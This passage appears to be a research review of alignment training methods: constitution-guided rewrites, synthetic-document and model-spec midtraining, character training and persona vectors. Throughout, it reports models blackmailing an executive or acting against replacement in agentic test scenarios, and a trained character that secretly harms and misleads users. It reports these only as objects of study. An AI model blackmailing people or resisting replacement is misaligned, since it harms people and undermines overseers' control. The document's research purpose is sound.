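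Training on the advice dataset worked as well as training on one 28 times its size. Leaving out the prompt rewrite changed the results by no more than the margin of error, but leaving out the final rewrite removed almost all of the benefit.

The 19% is surprising because those responses also came from sampling under an instruction, which had worked well on the scenarios that resembled the tests. But those scenarios had about ten times as much data, and the 3% came from the best of several instructions. The comparison therefore suggests that unedited responses weren't enough when the data was small and unlike the tests, but it doesn't show that editing generally beats sampling under an instruction.

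After training on the advice dataset, the model reasoned differently about Kyle. In a sample response, it considered five options, rejected blackmail as coercive and a violation of privacy, and accepted the wipe because the company's leaders had approved it. It also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in the automated assessment, ahead of models trained on either size of the test-like dataset.

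Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the experiment on Sonnet 4 is stronger evidence.

### What the final rewrite changes

In the final rewrite, Claude got a second attempt at each response, saw a section of the constitution and added more ethical reasoning. According to the appendix, the instruction in step 5 already included a relevant part of the constitution. The second attempt or the fuller reasoning may therefore matter more than seeing the constitution, but the researchers didn't test these factors separately.

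Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the drafts, revised them and then trained on the result, so this is a clear case of a model learning from edits of its own answers. No condition used answers that people had written independently, or answers that another instance of Claude had written to the same prompts with the constitution but without the draft. The large effect of the final rewrite is therefore evidence for improving the responses, but little evidence on whether the improvement has to start from a draft.

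de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried to isolate the reasons with smaller models. They had GPT-4.1 answer everyday questions that involved animals, then rewrite the answers to make concern for animal welfare more explicit. In a third version, it kept the recommendations but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones. For example, the rewritten answer advises moving a harmless spider outside because spiders may have experiences that matter, while the third version gives the same advice because it avoids a mess.

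They trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version and had a judge score its concern for animals on 200 new prompts. The first answers and the rewrites both produced higher scores than the practical version. But the judge scored expressed concern, which the practical answers deliberately left out. A model trained on those answers could protect animals equally well and still score lower. Testing which option a model chooses, with its explanation hidden from the judge, would help distinguish concern for animals from expressions of it.

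A simpler experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 150 math problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. The rate was similar (97.4%) when the loss ignored the boxed answers, so the model could learn the habit from the statement and the text around it.

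This result suggests that an explicit general statement helps a model apply a behaviour beyond the examples, but it doesn't show that reasons matter. The added sentence states a rule without explaining why anyone should follow it. Adding an unrelated sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems," raised the rate to 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain.

#### Reasons in the student's words

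De la Fuente and Conmy also varied which model rewrote the answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the first answers on animal welfare and on a second trait, self-preservation, and then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B, the target model, rewrote them with fuller reasons. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly but also reduced accuracy more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

In a follow-up, the target model scored 73% to 74% on GPQA before this training. After training on its own rewrites, it averaged 67% when the examples were about animal welfare and 69% when they were about self-preservation. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5, it scored between 57% and 60%. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered scores about as little as the target model's own, so using a capable reviser isn't necessarily harmful. But training on the larger Qwen model's rewrites produced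 less concern for animals than training on GPT-4.1's, with scores of 1.65 and 2.03 out of 5.

The damage may also be narrow. The choice of reviser made no clear difference on a test of general academic knowledge, and both kinds of training lowered mathematics performance by a similar amount. Still, the GPQA result suggests an advantage of Anthropic's setup, which is that when the target model is already a capable reviser, a developer can improve the reasons without bringing in another model's style.

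### Stories and documents about a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution without correcting answers. They suspected that in unfamiliar situations Claude falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. Sonnet 4 did behave worse in a test scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained base models on generated documents and then on ordinary chat transcripts to teach the conversational format.

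The first documents were 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act as the constitution describes. The stories weren't about blackmail, but they still reduced misalignment. Later datasets added blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, as well as stories that narrated a character's reasons and inner life. In some stories, the character set healthy boundaries or stayed calm in a hard conversation. With a large dataset of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

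The fall from 65% to 19% isn't directly comparable with the fall from 22% to 1%. The 22% is an average over three tests of the finished Sonnet 4, while the 65% is for blackmail alone in a model that had only a little chat training after pretraining. We therefore can't conclude from the final rate of 19% that documents work less well than advice.

The documents count as from-scratch examples because none were made by correcting the target model's response to a dilemma. But a new instance of Claude reviewed each draft against the constitution and could rewrite it, and another step scored the results and filtered out poor ones. The researchers don't report results without the rewriting step, so its effect here is unknown.

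To test the format, they had Claude invent questions that each set of documents could answer, then trained separate models on the questions paired with lightly rephrased text. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer details about it than those trained on the pairs. The difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values. One possible explanation for the made-up details is that a model trained to answer questions with facts it doesn't know also learns to invent such facts, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

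Models that had trained on the documents kept their lead over one that hadn't after the researchers applied RL aimed at reducing harmful behaviour. But even Claude Opus 4.5 still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe.

#### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less encouraging experiment. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AIs chose an aligned action. They trained a second copy on documents in which AIs chose a misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

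The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. On conversational tests, however, both sets of documents led to similar scores, which were at least as high as the third copy's. On tests that required the model to act, the three copies' average scores were statistically indistinguishable. The misaligned documents produced better results on one test of concern for human wellbeing. OpenAI's researchers suggest that either kind of document may make alignment a more prominent idea for the model.

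The two companies' results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's documents covered particular scenarios, while Anthropic's also discussed a broad statement of the model's character. Anthropic's later RL targeted harmful behaviour, which may have reinforced what the documents taught. On OpenAI's blackmail test, the model trained on aligned documents did better than the one trained on misaligned documents. But OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI avoided the alternative, so including reasons isn't always enough.

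### Documents that explain the demonstrations

Demonstrations may generalise badly because they fit more than one value. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this with preferences about cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model that prefers cream cheese to Brie might value affordability, American culture or neither. The researchers wrote two model specs (documents that describe how a model should behave) that explained the same preferences differently. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on generated documents about the first spec and another on generated documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

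The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion. The other copy more often endorsed pro-American positions on politics and culture. The documents alone had a weaker effect, so the cheese examples also contributed. Both copies trained on the same example answers, so neither the origin nor the wording of those answers can explain why the copies' values differed.

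Li and colleagues then tried the method, which they call model spec midtraining, on agentic misalignment. Their spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models first on documents about the spec, then on short conversations consistent with it. In the tests, the models instead handled a company's email and encountered evidence that they might be replaced.

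| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor spec-based conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Adding 41 million tokens of documents also let Qwen2.5-32B reach similar results with about a fortieth of the conversations. The total training data didn't shrink fortyfold, because the documents count too. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misalignment even without documents, so the test couldn't show any further benefit from adding them.

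The researchers also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They started with a spec containing five rules, then wrote two longer versions of equal length. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other split each rule into many smaller ones. Both versions reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. On Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with extra rules.

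#### Who wrote the conversations

Claude Opus, a stronger model, wrote the spec-based conversations used to train Qwen3-32B. de la Fuente and Conmy found that training on Opus's answers taught Qwen the target behaviour well but greatly reduced its accuracy on GPQA. They then had Qwen write its own answers and separately tried mixing Opus's answers with Qwen's answers to unrelated prompts.

| Training data for Qwen3-32B | GPQA accuracy | Misalignment rate |
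|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Opus's answers about the spec | 48% | 2–3% |
| Qwen's answers about the spec | 61% | 12% |
| Opus's answers, mixed with Qwen's answers to unrelated prompts | 69% | 4% |

Qwen's own answers preserved more accuracy, perhaps because they were familiar to the model, but taught less of the behaviour, perhaps because Qwen is worse than Opus at explaining the spec. The mixture avoided most of this trade-off. When Sonnet answered the unrelated prompts instead, GPQA accuracy was only 39%, so adding unrelated prompts wasn't enough. Some of the accuracy was lost because models gave no final answer, but they also did worse on the questions they answered.

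The order of training also mattered. When training on Qwen's answers to unrelated prompts came only after the spec training, accuracy recovered to 71%, but misalignment returned to 41%. These figures come from a separate series of runs, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its exact size.

Training with documents seemed to make the behaviour last longer. De la Fuente and Conmy took two models released by Li and colleagues, one trained with documents and one without, and trained both further on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the model without documents had lost 88% of its reduction in misalignment, compared with 39% for the model with documents. They ran this comparison only once.

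### Building a character from two sources

Some developers want to teach a model a style of answering along with values. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this for 11 characters, including a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and one that secretly tries to harm its users. They trained in two stages, using both another model's answers and the target model's own text.

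The researchers began each character with a handwritten constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character using the constitution, and the target model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then trained the target model with DPO, plus an SFT term, to prefer GLM's answers to its own. As in DITTO, they wanted the model to learn most of the differences between the two sets of answers.

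In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both speakers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these 12,000 transcripts. The reflections often restated the constitution in new words or added details that the constitution lacked.

One test of whether a character lasted had the trained model continue a conversation that began with an ordinary answer from the original model. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the continuation. Between the first training stage and the end of both stages, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B. A judge also found the fully trained models more coherent than the first-stage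 models in 75% to 88% of comparisons.

The gain from the second stage is hard to attribute to the model having written the text itself, because that stage also added more training, different kinds of text and multi-turn conversations. The researchers list varying the source of the transcripts as future work. Under the gradient account, training a model on its own unfiltered samples should also cause no average change at first. Perhaps repeated descriptions of the character reduced the model's uncertainty about it, or the unusual prompts brought out details that ordinary conversations didn't.

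Maiya and colleagues also asked each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, had a judge identify the trait, and used the results to rank about 150 traits. The rankings of the three target models had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. The researchers see this as convergence on one character. But GLM wrote the preferred answers for all three models and was also the judge, so the models may partly have converged on GLM's version of a loving assistant.

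The researchers report little or no effect on general abilities, except for the harmful character, which they trained to give misleading answers. But Qwen's scores changed more than this suggests. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a character devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose from 59.5% to about 70% with both.

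### Predicting traits before training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors to help developers predict which traits a dataset will teach before training on it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading or writing text. To find one, the researchers average the activations when instructions bring out a trait, such as sycophancy, and subtract the average when instructions suppress it.

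Their "projection difference" compares each training answer with the answer the target model would give to the same prompt:

ΔP = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, y′ᵢ)] · v.

Here yᵢ is the training answer to prompt xᵢ, y′ᵢ is the model's own answer, a is the average activation over an answer, v is the persona vector scaled to length 1, and N is the number of prompts. A positive value predicts that training will strengthen the trait.

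Like the expected SFT update, this measure depends on the difference between the source and the model. An answer can be sycophantic without teaching sycophancy if the model would have been just as sycophantic. For an edited example, the draft can serve as y′, so the value depends only on what the reviser changed. A similar measurement could test the explanation for why Anthropic's filtered samples were weak. If the explanation is right, those samples should differ little from the model's ordinary answers along a direction for ethical reasoning, while the samples made with the best instruction should differ more.

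The measure covers only traits for which someone has made a vector. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a related check that can continue during training. It uses seven trait directions from the model before fine-tuning and tracks how far the model's average activation moves along each one.

Harmful examples are another reason to measure traits as well as mistakes. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models on answers to everyday questions, written under an instruction to be evil. Both models became much more malicious across a range of prompts but lost almost no general knowledge. When the researchers instead trained the models on an existing dataset of incorrect advice, the models' answers showed almost no malice, but their general knowledge got worse. The datasets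 came from different sources, so they may differ in more than the attitude behind the answers. Still, the result resembles Anthropic's in reverse, since two sets of bad answers taught very different dispositions.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that subliminal learning also shows up in activations. The activations of students trained on number sequences moved steadily towards the teacher's direction for its trait, but similarity to that direction stayed at about 0.1 when the teacher had written the numbers under a neutral instruction. The instructions Anthropic removed might therefore have affected Sonnet 4 through subtle word choices as well as through the ethical reasons stated in the transcripts. Retraining on the transcripts without those reasons would show how much they contributed.

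Activations can also be a poor guide to how traits relate. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of a Qwen model, almost all trained to show a different trait. The activations of every pair had shifted in partly similar directions, largely because fine-tuning itself caused a shared shift. Even without that shared shift, traits with opposite behaviours didn't appear as opposite directions. A developer who trains a model to be kind should therefore measure kindness directly, because a lower reading for cruelty may not mean the model has become kinder.
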